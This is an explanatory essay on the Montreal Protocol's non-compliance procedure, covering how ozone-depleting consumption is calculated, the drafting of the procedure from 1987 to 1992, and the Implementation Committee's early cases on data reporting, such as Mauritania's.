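# The Ozone Treaty's Non-Compliance Procedure and Its Lessons for AI Agreements

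## What the ozone treaty requires and how a breach shows up

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty under which states phase out the industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. That ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and sea life. In the early 1970s scientists began to warn that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, could thin the ozone layer. Governments adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in 1985, which provided for research and monitoring but required no cuts. The Protocol, with binding cuts, followed in September 1987 and came into force in January 1989. The Protocol now has 198 Parties (the states that have accepted it, plus the European Union), and the ozone layer is healing, according to the Earth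 Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), a report on that year's talks.

Countries have still missed the Protocol's targets, and the Parties deal with them through a non-compliance procedure. A standing committee asks the country for an explanation and works out a dated recovery plan with it. Aid supports the plan, and trade measures are kept in reserve. Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI must also decide what happens when a signatory falls short. In the ozone treaty, falling short has a precise meaning, and much of the test is arithmetic.

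### Production, consumption and the yearly limit

*Compliance and Transition*, by the lawyer Jacob Werksman (1996), lists four main duties that the Protocol places on an industrialised country. The country must keep its production and consumption of the controlled chemicals within limits, restrict trade in them with countries outside the treaty, report statistics, and pay into a fund for developing countries.

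The treaty lists the controlled chemicals in annexes. Annex A covers the substances in the original agreement, five CFCs and three halons (bromine compounds used to put out fires). Later annexes cover more CFCs and some solvents, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that industry adopted as less harmful substitutes, and the fumigant methyl bromide. In 2016 the Parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases.

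"Consumption" is a term of art here. In the treaty text that the Ozone Secretariat publishes, Article 1 defines it as

consumption = production + imports − exports

for a given year. How much gas a repair shop actually uses, or how much leaks out, does not enter into it. A country that imports 100 tonnes and locks them in a warehouse has consumed 100 tonnes; when somebody takes them out five years later, that year's figure stays the same. Production has its own exclusions. It leaves out whatever a country destroys by an approved method, whatever it recycles, and whatever it uses up entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. (So a plant may lawfully make any amount of a banned CFC, provided all of it turns into something else.)

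Some of these chemicals do far more damage per tonne than others, so the treaty weights each by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP). In Annex A, CFC-11 and CFC-12 have an ODP of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon-1301 has 10. HCFC-22, in Annex C, has an ODP of 0.055, so about 18 tonnes of it count the same as one tonne of CFC-12. Multiplying tonnes by ODP gives ODP-tonnes, which can be added together. Article 3 requires a separate total for each group of substances, so a country cannot make up for exceeding its CFC limit by staying below its halon limit. HFCs have negligible ODP, so the treaty measures them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

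The limit itself is a percentage of the country's own past level, its baseline. Take an invented industrialised country in 1994. In 1986, the baseline year, it consumed 1,000 ODP-tonnes of Annex A CFCs, and the rule for 1994 is 25 per cent of baseline, so its limit is 250. The year's figures are these:

| | CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) | CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) | ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 300 t | 0 t | 300 |
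| Imports | 20 t | 50 t | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Exports | 100 t | 0 t | 100 |
| Consumption | | | 300 + 60 − 100 = 260 |

The country is in breach by 10 ODP-tonnes. It would have complied if it had imported 12.5 tonnes less CFC-113 (12.5 × 0.8 = 10) or exported another 10 tonnes of CFC-12. Since 1993, a country may not subtract exports to non-Parties, so if 30 of those 100 tonnes had gone to a state outside the treaty, consumption would have been 290 ODP-tonnes. The factory's 300 ODP-tonnes must also stay within a separate limit on production, which in 1994 was likewise a quarter of the 1986 level, with a margin for supplying developing countries.

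### Two timetables

Developing countries got more time. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of Annex A substances per head could put off the cuts for ten years. The treaty's jargon for such a state is an "Article 5 country". The Ozone Secretariat's summary of the CFC controls gives these dates for the Annex A CFCs:

| | Industrialised countries | Article 5 countries |
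|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
| Cut of 50 per cent | – | 1 January 2005 |
| Cut of 75 per cent | 1 January 1994 | – |
| Cut of 85 per cent | – | 1 January 2007 |
| Cut of 100 per cent | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 2010 |

The late baseline let Article 5 countries increase their use for some years before any limit applied. Growth up to 1997 could also raise the later limit, because the baseline depended on average consumption in 1995–97. But the baseline could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per head. For a country of ten million people, this cap is 3,000 ODP-tonnes, so its baseline would be 2,000 if it had averaged 2,000, but only 3,000 if it had averaged 3,500.

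Even the final cut had exceptions. The Parties can permit "essential uses", and Article 2A let industrialised countries keep making CFCs after 1996 to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 countries. That allowance started from each producer's average production for this purpose in 1995–97. It fell to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005 and 15 per cent in 2007, and ended in 2010. Whether a CFC plant running in an industrialised country in 1998 breached the treaty therefore depended on where its output went.

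The substitutes follow the same pattern with later dates. Industrialised countries' consumption limit for HCFCs reached zero in 2020. Article 5 countries froze their HCFC consumption in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010 and must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment. The HFC limits never reach zero. One group of Article 5 countries has had a freeze since 2024 and must come down to 20 per cent of baseline by 2045, while a second group may start its freeze in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 15 per cent.

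Under Article 5, developing countries' capacity to comply also "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial help and technology transfer. If a developing country has done all it practicably can and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it may notify the Secretariat. Nobody may then invoke the non-compliance procedure against it until the Parties have met and decided what to do.

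Most of the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union had no such cushion. Werksman explains that the Soviet Union joined in November 1988 as an industrialised country because of its economic profile and high consumption. It broke up three years later, and Russia inherited the 1996 deadline without the Soviet economy that had been expected to meet it.

### Which rules bind whom

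The 1987 text required much less than the table above shows. Parties have since tightened it repeatedly. Whether a new rule binds a country depends on whether it was adopted as an adjustment or an amendment.

An adjustment changes the numbers for a chemical that the treaty already controls, such as the size of a cut or its date. Under Article 2, the Parties first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided it includes a majority of the Article 5 countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every Party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out. No parliament has to ratify it. This is an unusual power for a treaty body. Its legal basis is that a state consents to Article 2 when it ratifies the Protocol, and so accepts in advance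 that the other Parties may move its deadlines.

Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, two-thirds of the Parties voting can adopt an amendment, but, as is usual in treaty law, it binds only the Parties that ratify it. Unless the amendment provides otherwise, it binds none of them until two-thirds of all Parties have ratified it.

The Copenhagen meeting of 1992 used an adjustment to bring forward the end of the CFCs and an amendment to put HCFCs and methyl bromide under control. Russia had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment by June 1996, Werksman notes, so it had no obligations under it. The CFC deadline of 1 January 1996 still bound Russia because it was set by adjustment. In 1997, the Parties noted in Decision IX/10 that many of them had yet to ratify the amendments of 1990 and 1992. By November 2025, every amendment had 197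 ratifications except the newest, the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which had 169.

### The trade ban on outsiders

Article 4 is aimed at countries that stay outside the treaty and does not penalize Parties that break their limits.

Each Party had to ban imports of Annex A substances from non-Parties from 1 January 1990, and exports to them from 1 January 1993. Similar bans for other substances came later. The article also provides for bans on products that contain the chemicals, and it forbids new subsidies for exports that would help non-Parties make them. Without such rules, a CFC producer could have moved to a non-Party and sold back into the Parties' markets. A non-Party can be exempt from the ban if the Parties find that it complies with the limits and it has submitted data to show this. Duncan Brack reports in a study of trade and the Protocol that the negotiators themselves later disagreed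 about the relative importance of the trade measures' aims, and scholars still argue over how much the ban explains.

A Party that exceeds its CFC limit, by contrast, remains a Party, and Article 4 does not restrict its trade with other Parties. However, the article defines non-Parties substance by substance, so a Protocol member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-Party for trade in that chemical. Under Article 4A, a Party that cannot stop producing a substance after its phase-out date must ban its own exports of used, recycled and reclaimed stock, except for destruction. This narrow duty falls on that Party, not on its trading partners. Any harsher measure, such as suspending a Party's trading rights, requires a decision by the Parties in the particular case.

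### The bodies, and where the evidence comes from

The Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all members, takes those decisions. The Ozone Secretariat, a small United Nations office in Nairobi, collects countries' reports and supports the meetings. Compliance cases go first to the Implementation Committee. The Meeting elects the Committee's ten member Parties for two-year terms, taking geographical balance into account. Under the procedure's 1998 text, the Committee normally meets twice a year and can only make recommendations. Even so, seats on it can matter a lot to governments. A dispute over the Eastern European nomination delayed the close of the November 2025 Meeting until late at night, and the Parties eventually called an extraordinary meeting in 2026 on the Committee's membership.

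The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a body of experts, advises the Parties on substitutes, costs and technical problems. In the 1990s its working group on the formerly communist countries also made visits to gather data. Werksman counts this task among the Committee's more controversial responsibilities, and the experts could carry it out informally and with a low profile.

Two funds help countries pay for compliance. The Parties set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to cover the extra costs that Article 5 countries incur in complying. The industrialised Parties refill it every three years, and the round agreed in 2023 came to just under $1 billion. Russia and its neighbours mostly did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so they turned to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds several kinds of environmental projects. The GEF is not formally part of the Protocol and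 has its own governing council.

All of these bodies work from national statistics. Article 7 requires each Party to report, within nine months of the end of each year, how much of every controlled substance it produced, used as feedstock, destroyed, and traded with Parties and with non-Parties. A country that exceeds its limit in January 2024 therefore need not report it until the end of September 2025. Each Party must also report baseline figures, using best estimates if it has nothing better, because without a baseline the Secretariat has no limit to compare the yearly figures with. Failing to report the required data is itself a breach of the treaty.

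The Secretariat does the calculation from the worked example for each Party and gives the results to the Committee. The first substantive item on the agenda of a recent session was the Secretariat's presentation of the Parties' data. Other Parties may raise doubts about a country, and the Secretariat may ask its own questions. But the Committee has no inspectors, and it may gather information in a country only at that country's invitation. The political scientist David Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that in its first years the Committee's attention to reporting went virtually all to missing data, and little to the quality of the data it had. Measurements of the air provide an outside check, though mostly on world totals, and they have at times shown far more gas than the reports account for. Nearly every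 breach that reaches the Committee is discovered because the country concerned reported figures that reveal it or failed to report any.

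## Drafting the procedure, 1987 to 1992

The negotiators at Montreal in 1987 expected some countries to miss the targets, but they did not agree on what would happen then. The United States had proposed an elaborate procedure, based on its review of the way many other treaties dealt with breaches. The proposal came in the final stages of the talks, and according to Victor, some European participants thought it was a tactic to clutter the agenda. The negotiators had neither the time nor the consensus to settle the details, so they wrote one sentence, Article 8, under which the Parties were to "consider and approve" a procedure at their first meeting.

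They missed that deadline. At the first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, a group of lawyers led by Patrick Széll, a British government lawyer, discussed the subject. The group thought a revised American proposal was "a good basis for further discussion" but could not finish its work, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 1989), which provides the Ozone Secretariat. In *Decision I/8* the Parties then set up a working group of legal experts, open to all governments, and gave it until 1 November to submit proposals.

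### A committee with no power to judge

Lawyers from thirty countries met in Geneva that July, with Széll again in the chair. The United States, the Netherlands and Australia had submitted written proposals, but the group followed no existing model. Victor reports that Széll drew up a list of elements after a brainstorming session, and that the list was still more or less intact in 1996.

Governments were willing to give up very little power. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1989), the experts agreed that the procedure should be simple and non-confrontational. They wanted the Secretariat to be an administrator, not a judge. Only the Meeting of the Parties would make decisions, which "should be recommendatory rather than mandatory". A number of delegates ruled out any supranational body to review countries' data. Some saw no need for a new committee,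 since the Meeting's own officers could do the work, but the group settled on an Implementation Committee of five Parties, without judicial or even "quasi-judicial" functions.

Most delegations wanted the Parties to adopt the procedure by an ordinary decision because a decision, unlike an amendment, would cover every Party at once. Others worried about the position of an outvoted minority and feared that the procedure might gradually become mandatory.

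In London in June 1990, the Parties adopted an interim procedure with a five-member committee. Norway and some others thought it too weak, so the Parties sent the legal experts back to work on a stronger one. The interim text let the Committee make recommendations only when the Meeting asked for them. At its first session, in December 1990, the Committee asked for the right to make them on its own initiative. It also wanted to contact Parties directly and to meet at least twice a year, and it suggested time limits for replies. UNEP's *Note by the Secretariat* (1991), issued that March, passed these requests on to the experts.

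### Who wanted what

Most governments took little part in the drafting, and Victor thinks the procedure probably benefited from their "benign neglect". Australia, Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom and the European Commission led the work. The Soviet Union and Argentina took part throughout.

The toughest detailed text came from the European Community. UNEP circulated it in April 1991 as *Non-Compliance Procedure* (1991). Besides offering help with data collection, the Community matched particular failures with particular responses:

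| Failure | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Repeated neglect in reporting data | Treatment as a non-Party for trade |
| Misuse of an allowance for extra production | Loss of the allowance for a number of years |
| Missing a freeze or a cut | Larger cuts in later years, or treatment as a non-Party for trade |
| Missing the limits despite help from the Multilateral Fund, without having used the Article 5 notice of inadequate help | Treatment as a non-Party for trade, or loss of benefits such as the ten-year delay or Fund money |
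| Failing to apply the trade ban, to the benefit of non-Parties | Treatment as a non-Party for trade |

The Community thus proposed to turn the Article 4 trade ban against members too.

The other experts were cautious. Many liked listing possible responses but firmly opposed calling them sanctions or punitive measures, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1991). Three doubted that the group had the competence to draw up a list. The experts also argued about the Secretariat, which the Community wanted to refer a suspicious case to the Committee once three months had passed without a satisfactory answer. The group thought that a neutral office should not be able to start cases as a state could, even though the Secretariat received much of the evidence. The group drafted a compromise, but the Brazilian expert reserved his government's position even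 on that. Victor describes a few active developing countries, mainly Latin American, as suspicious of a stringent process.

The United States was also turning away from a strong procedure, but for a different reason. It was involved in disputes over the new Multilateral Fund. Most donors regarded their contributions as a legal obligation, while the United States regarded its own as voluntary, and the wording of the Fund agreement did not settle the point. Victor's interviews suggest that American officials no longer wanted a strong procedure because their own country might be found in non-compliance over its payments. The worry was reasonable, because UNEP's *Note by the Secretariat* (1991), issued that August, listed "non-payment of contributions to the Multilateral Fund" as a possible breach.

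By then the Parties had given the experts clearer instructions. In *Decision III/2* of June 1991, they asked the experts to list possible breaches and the measures that the Meeting might take in response, bearing in mind "the need to provide all assistance possible", particularly to developing countries. At the same meeting, the Parties doubled the Committee's size to ten.

The measures soon became less specific. In August the Secretariat still suggested that the Parties might declare a state a non-Party, for one or more articles and for a fixed time, or give it a revised schedule of cuts. By 8 November both ideas were gone, and the experts had a list of three short items, which UNEP issued as *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991). The experts still disagreed on some issues the following April and left them to the Parties, as UNEP's *Report of the Third Meeting of the Implementation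 Committee* (1992) records.

The Parties met in Copenhagen on 23–25 November 1992 (UNEP, *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*, 1992). In *Decision IV/5* they adopted the procedure and the three items almost word for word. They did not adopt the list of possible breaches, so the decision left open whether a country that failed to pay into the Fund was in non-compliance.

### The 1992 text, step by step

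Under the text in UNEP's *Annex IV* to the Copenhagen report, a case can start in three ways.

Another Party can write to the Secretariat with its doubts and supporting information. The Secretariat has two weeks to send a copy to the country concerned, which has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it. The file then goes to the Committee.

If the Secretariat notices a possible breach while preparing its report on the Parties' data, it may ask the country for information. If three months pass without an answer, or if letters and diplomatic contacts fail to resolve the matter, it must include the case in its report to the Meeting and inform the Committee. But the request is optional, and Victor points out that until the Secretariat makes one formally, this provision does not oblige it to take the case further.

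Finally, a country that concludes it cannot fully comply "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts" may report itself by writing to the Secretariat to explain why. These self-submissions seem to have been a late idea. They are absent from the 1989 draft, from the European Community's text, and from the paragraphs the experts had agreed by April 1991. Yet the first formal submissions the Committee received, in 1995, were self-submissions.

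A complaint made in spring can lead to a decision in the same year, provided nobody needs extra time. Suppose one Party complains about another on 1 March. The second Party receives a copy by 15 March and has until mid-June to reply. The Committee must make its report available six weeks before the Meeting of the Parties, so if the Meeting opens on 23 November, the report is due by 12 October. The Committee only had to consider the case "as soon as practicable", but the Parties added further time limits when they revised the procedure in 1998.

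The Committee's ten members are states, and their representatives speak for their governments. Victor contrasts this with the International Labour Organization, where most members of the supervisory committees serve as individual experts. Governments deliberately chose state members for the ozone committee because it handles both technical and political questions, and they wanted to answer the political ones themselves. The text also gives environmental groups and other outsiders no right to attend.

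Such a committee will sometimes have to examine one of its own members. The European Community had proposed electing five substitutes, so that another country from the same region could replace a member under examination. The Parties chose a simpler rule. A country with a case before the Committee may join the discussion whether or not it is a member, but no Party involved in the matter may take part in the "elaboration and adoption" of the recommendations. On a natural reading, this also excludes a member that made the complaint.

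The Committee has to seek an "amicable solution" that respects the Protocol's provisions. In April 1991 the experts listed "amicable solution" among the terms that might need clarifying, but the final text does not define it. Because the solution must respect the Protocol, the Committee can discuss with a country how and how soon it will get back within its limit, but it cannot agree to a different limit.

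The Committee's recommendations go to the Meeting of the Parties, which may "decide upon and call for steps to bring about full compliance". These words were already in the 1989 draft, although the experts had concluded at the same meeting that decisions should only be recommendations. The final text leaves open how far a decision binds a country that objects. The Committee gained the right to make recommendations without waiting for a request, but not the right to settle what the treaty means. In August 1991, the Secretariat had suggested providing legal interpretation itself, with a special group of lawyers for harder questions. In Copenhagen, the Parties declared that responsibility for interpretation rests "ultimately with the Parties themselves".

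### Assistance, cautions and suspension

The indicative list of measures in UNEP's *Annex V* has only three items. Item A is assistance, including technical advice, technology, money, training, and help with collecting and reporting data. Item B is "issuing cautions". Item C is the suspension, with or without a time limit, of "specific rights and privileges under the Protocol", including those concerning production, consumption, trade, technology transfer and the financial mechanism.

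Item C could hurt a country badly. For example, the Parties could suspend an industrialised country's right to trade in CFCs with other members, leaving it in much the same position as a non-member for that trade. They could withdraw its permission to make extra CFCs for developing countries, or its right to take part in "industrial rationalization", by which one Party transfers production allowances to another. A developing country might lose its payments from the Fund or, arguably, its ten-year delay. The Parties first had occasion to consider such a step against a member in December 1995, over Russia's exports.

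Nearly every penalty in the European Community's table would fit under item C. The exception is the demand for larger cuts in later years, which adds a duty rather than suspending a right. But the Community had tied its penalties to particular failures, and the adopted list does not. The list also does not require the Parties to try assistance and cautions before suspension. In 1992, a government could not have worked out from the list what would happen if it missed a target by 10 per cent.

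Victor called the list weak. He wrote in 1996 that it appeared to have had no effect on Parties' behaviour and would have none in the future. On his account, the experts could not agree whether the Committee should pass strict judgements, so a vague list was the most they could achieve.

### Why the ordinary remedies fitted badly

International law already had ways of dealing with a broken treaty. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, sets out how states settle disputes. They must first negotiate, and may then ask a third party to mediate. Arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice is compulsory only between states that have accepted it in advance. Otherwise, one of them can request a conciliation commission, which makes non-binding recommendations. Victor found in 1996 that states had never used such procedures under a multilateral environmental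 agreement, despite many breaches.

A dispute of this sort needs a claimant, and one is hard to find for ozone depletion. CFCs released anywhere mix through the whole atmosphere, so a country that uses 10 ODP-tonnes too many harms everybody very slightly. The lawyer Günther Handl (1997) explains in *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* that international courts take a narrow view of which states count as injured. A state that cannot show that its own rights were infringed may have no standing to bring a claim on behalf of the world.

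Handl also thought litigation was out of proportion to most cases. Environmental treaties change often, so questions of compliance come up all the time, and many are minor. A country may have missed its target because it lacked the means to meet it, rather than by choice. A legal claim against it would be slow and hostile, and would be about a past fault, when the other Parties mostly want to know when the country will be back within its limit.

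The law of treaties offers a different remedy for a "material breach", roughly a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (a separate treaty from the Vienna Convention on ozone), the other parties can suspend the treaty in whole or in part if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach can also suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

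Suspending an obligation in response to a breach can work when a treaty is an exchange. If one state stops honouring a tariff deal, its partner can raise its own tariffs against that state alone. A state cannot direct its CFC emissions at a single country in this way. If Party A exceeds its limit and Party B responds by suspending its own duty to cut, the amount of CFCs in the air increases over every country. Handl therefore thought that suspending an environmental treaty would make little sense and might be counterproductive.

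Item C avoids most of this trouble because it takes away only the offender's benefits and leaves everyone's duty to cut in place. But the drafters required any suspension to be "in accordance with the applicable rules of international law", which points back to Article 60 and its requirement of a material breach. This also raises a question about voting, because Article 60 requires the other parties to be unanimous before they suspend a treaty collectively, whereas the Meeting of the Parties can outvote a minority.

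### Breach or non-compliance?

The Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi put the underlying problem in the title of an article that both Victor and Handl cite, *Breach of Treaty or Non-Compliance?* (1993). The question is whether the procedure has replaced the idea of a legal breach with something milder, or whether "non-compliance" only comes first and the ordinary law is still available afterwards. Koskenniemi cared about enforcement, and in a line that Handl quotes, he wrote that the need now was less for new treaties than for "more effective implementation of existing ones".

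Whether the procedure replaces the ordinary law of treaty breach matters most to a country that is keeping to an agreed recovery plan. If it does, the country has no further legal responsibility for exceeding its limit. Otherwise, it is still responsible and has a duty to stop. It may also owe reparation, and another state could in principle pursue it whatever the Committee had arranged.

Much of the drafting history favours replacement. The experts refused to speak of sanctions and denied the Committee any judicial role. The self-submission route would be odd if a country that used it were simply confessing to an illegal act. In June 1991 the Parties endorsed the view that dispute settlement and the new procedure were "two distinct and separate procedures".

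The non-compliance procedure is separate from Article 11, but its wording indicates that it does not replace it. The procedure applies "without prejudice to" Article 11. Parties must report the results of any Article 11 proceedings to the Meeting, which may issue an interim call while those proceedings are under way. These provisions would be unnecessary if the new procedure had replaced Article 11. The Committee remarked in December 1990 that in some cases non-compliance proceedings could in practice be the first step towards arbitration. In April 1991, one expert wanted to give Article 11 formal primacy, and another proposed that the non-compliance procedure should always come first. The adopted text contains neither rule, so a state can apparently use both procedures at once.

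So breach still exists as a legal idea, but it is doubtful that it matters much in practice, since a remedy that no state uses puts little pressure on anyone. Völkerrechtsblog's *In Between the Lines* notes that a 2024 advisory opinion on climate change from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used both "breach" and "failure to comply" for the same conduct. An opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treats the terms similarly. This makes it harder to argue that non-compliance is a separate and milder category. But the opinions concern states' duties on climate change, and they do not settle whether a country that is following an agreed ozone plan can still face a legal claim.

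### Strict duties and weak supervision

According to Victor, Széll, who had chaired the work, later said the Montreal Protocol illustrates that the stricter a treaty's obligations are, the looser its supervision tends to be. At the Copenhagen meeting, for example, the Parties brought the end of CFCs in industrialised countries forward to 1996 and adopted a procedure whose only penalties were optional and unspecified.

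Victor agrees and offers an explanation. Many countries, especially developing ones, joined to escape the trade ban on non-Parties, without knowing exactly how they would meet the targets. They could not exempt themselves from the harder parts, because the Protocol allows no reservations. They also had reason to fear that the Fund's money would fall short, and they did not much trust the donors. These countries had little to gain from a powerful committee, and they helped draft the procedure. On this account, the trade ban and the prohibition on reservations, usually counted among the treaty's strengths, weakened its supervision.

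The explanation fits the Latin American states better than the United States, which objected over its payments, not its ability to give up CFCs. One could stretch it to cover both, since each government was wary of supervision where it might fall short. An inverse relation seen in one treaty could also have other causes, probably including the order of events. Governments had already accepted binding cuts when the lawyers began work in 1989, so those that wanted stronger supervision could no longer make it a condition of the original deal.

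Victor does not think this pattern is inevitable. He believes strong commitments "can and often must" go together with strong controls, and he advises negotiators to settle the two as a package. He also suggests allowing some relief to a country that has been through a series of direct exchanges with the committee, so that governments unsure of meeting their targets have less reason to fear a strict procedure.

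## The Committee's first five years: getting countries to report, 1990 to 1995

The Implementation Committee received its first formal cases only in 1995, when Russia and four other formerly communist countries gave notice that they expected to miss the CFC deadline. Until then it dealt mostly with missing statistics. By April 1992, 28 developing countries owed figures for 1990, and only eight had sent a complete set, according to UNEP. Among richer countries, Greece, Italy and Portugal had not reported properly, and the former Soviet Union had sent one set of figures that also covered Ukraine and Belarus, which were separate Parties.

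Committee members blamed developing countries' trouble with reporting mainly on their customs services, which had high staff turnover, little training and few specialists for staff to learn from. The international customs codes also made reporting harder, because they lacked a separate number for each controlled chemical and nobody could change them before 1996.

Reporting gaps affected funding as well as compliance, because without figures nobody could tell whether a developing country was under the threshold for aid and the ten-year delay.

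### What Victor counted

Victor studied the reports of the Committee's first twelve meetings, from December 1990 to December 1995. He asked two things of each passage of substance: whether it concerned data reporting or something else, and whether it was general or about a particular country. This gave him four categories, and he counted the lines in each. He also interviewed people involved, including Széll and Hugo Schally, the Austrian diplomat who presided over the Committee in 1994 and 1995. (Both men had some stake in the procedure's reputation, and both commented on his draft.)

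Added up by period, his line counts are these:

| | Data, general | Data, particular countries | Other matters, general | Other matters, particular countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 (four meetings) | 315 | 36 | 79 | 10 | 440 |
| 1993 (three) | 249 | 146 | 3 | 34 | 432 |
| 1994 (two) | 596 | 147 | 10 | 140 | 893 |
| 1995 (three) | 161 | 184 | 49 | 676 | 1,070 |

Discussion of particular countries took up about 10 per cent of the lines in the Committee's reports in 1990–92 and 80 per cent in 1995. Most of the 1995 figure comes from the five formal cases, which fill 600 lines. But in November 1993, when no formal case was under way or expected, three-quarters of the report was already about particular countries. The share fell back in 1994, largely because of one long debate that July about how to classify developing countries.

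Victor did the coding alone and by hand, and the number of lines in a report is a rough measure of attention. Line counts measure what the Committee discussed, not whether the discussion helped, so he had to trace individual cases to find that out.

He also noticed that the Secretariat raised nearly all the data problems, since it could easily see which reports had not arrived, while countries themselves volunteered their problems with the limits on the chemicals. Poland, for instance, expected its supply of CFCs from the European Community to stop, and asked to import more than its limit in 1994 and 1995. The Committee refused. It repeatedly told such countries that it had neither the authority nor the wish to tailor the treaty to them.

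### Calling countries in

In 1993 the Committee began asking the most persistent non-reporters to explain themselves in person. Before its November meeting, the Secretariat wrote to ten of them. According to UNEP, only two replied. Burkina Faso sent its data, but Belarus sent an answer that the Secretariat found insufficient, so the Committee still had nine countries to question.

The Committee repeated the exercise in October 1994, this time with countries that had received help from the Multilateral Fund. Ten of them got a letter telling them to report by 15 September or come and explain why they hadn't. According to UNEP, three reported and the other seven received invitations to explain.

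Victor thus had sixteen cases, which turned out as follows:

| | November 1993 | October 1994 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought data, or sent it shortly before | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Came, but without the data | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither came nor reported | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Invited | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The four that did not cooperate were Togo, Trinidad and Tobago, Lebanon and Swaziland. The Maldives did not attend either, but it had just submitted its data. Of those that came without data, Antigua and Barbuda and the Central African Republic described their difficulties and offered timetables. Iran and Syria produced data in 1993 but were invited back in 1994, so the sixteen cases involve fourteen countries. A country that brought "some data" had therefore not necessarily finished reporting.

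Victor thinks the invitations helped by setting a deadline. This seems right, because many reports arrived just before a meeting. But he had no comparison group of equally late countries that the Committee had not invited, and some of the fourteen were already running projects to collect the figures. He concludes that for developing countries the Fund's money, which paid for surveys and staff, mattered much more than the Committee did. Every developing country with a long-standing programme under the Fund had reported its baseline by the time he wrote.

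In 1995, fifteen Parties, all developing countries, were still more than two years late in reporting baseline figures for CFCs and halons. Only three of them had been on the same list a year before, so most latecomers eventually reported.

Yearly reporting was worse. In 1994 a third of the Parties had not reported for 1992, and in 1995 about half had not reported for 1993. Victor found that the Committee had done little about this. The figure of one half may overstate the gap. In August 1995 the Committee observed that, measured against total consumption, the rate of reporting was "in fact very good", according to UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002). In other words, many of the missing countries used very little of the controlled substances. However, Russia, one of the largest remaining producers, was also late with its 1993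 figures.

### Aid in return for baseline data

Donor governments wanted stronger measures than invitations. They were paying for surveys in countries that then reported no data, and those countries kept their aid because the Secretariat provisionally classified them as Article 5 countries until their data arrived. In October 1994 the Parties limited this provisional status in Decision VI/5, which the Committee had helped to prepare.

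Under that decision, as UNEP summarises it, a developing country with provisional status could lose it in either of two ways:

- It failed to report the required data within two years, and had not asked the Committee and the Fund's Executive Committee for help.
- It failed to report its base-year data within one year after the Executive Committee approved its country programme (a national phase-out plan, which usually began with a survey of the chemicals in use) and its funding for a national ozone office.

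Victor calls this the first explicit link between a Party's compliance and the benefits it drew from the treaty. Some Committee members from developing countries worried that the terms would not allow for how hard it was to gather the figures. The drafters addressed this concern partly by asking for little, since the treaty accepts best estimates and the Fund often paid outside consultants to make them.

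Victor adds that no such condition applied to the yearly reports. That is true of the 1994 decision, but the Fund had its own conditions. UNEP ran many of the projects that set up national ozone offices. It told the Committee that it released no further payments until a country had met its reporting obligations, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995), which covers the Committee's twelfth meeting. The Executive Committee had also made reporting a condition of approving such projects. Countries that wanted this money were therefore already under some pressure to report their yearly data.

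### Mauritania

The Committee first used the 1994 rule against Mauritania, which had joined the Protocol that year. France was carrying out Mauritania's country programme as part of its contribution to the Fund, but Mauritania had not reported its baseline data. The Secretariat wrote repeatedly to the government, directly and through France, without success.

The Committee took up the case in Vienna at the end of November 1995. One member did not object to acting but was concerned that some Parties did not know all their obligations or could not meet them. According to UNEP, the Committee then recommended that Mauritania be ineligible for the Fund's assistance until it reported.

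The proposal that went to the Meeting of the Parties a few days later was harsher, at least in its wording. In UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995), Schally describes a recommendation to reclassify Mauritania as a Party not operating under Article 5 until it supplied the data. Mauritania would then have lost the ten-year delay as well as the aid. Read literally, the recommendation would have required it to give up CFCs by 1 January 1996, less than four weeks after the Meeting closed.

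Mauritania had a delegation in Vienna, and before the Meeting ended on 7 December, Schally reported that the data had arrived. The Parties withdrew the draft decision, at most ten days after the Committee opened its session.

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, since so many letters had failed. The speed of the response also suggests that the government already had the figures or a way to estimate them. If so, the threat overcame inattention or delay in the government rather than a real inability to report. UNEP's first workshop for ozone officers from French-speaking Africa, held that September, may also have helped.

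The rule worked again in 1998. North Korea's country programme had been approved in February 1997, but the country had not reported its baseline data. In July 1998 the Committee recommended that North Korea lose its Article 5 status unless it reported by 30 September. According to UNEP, it reported in time.

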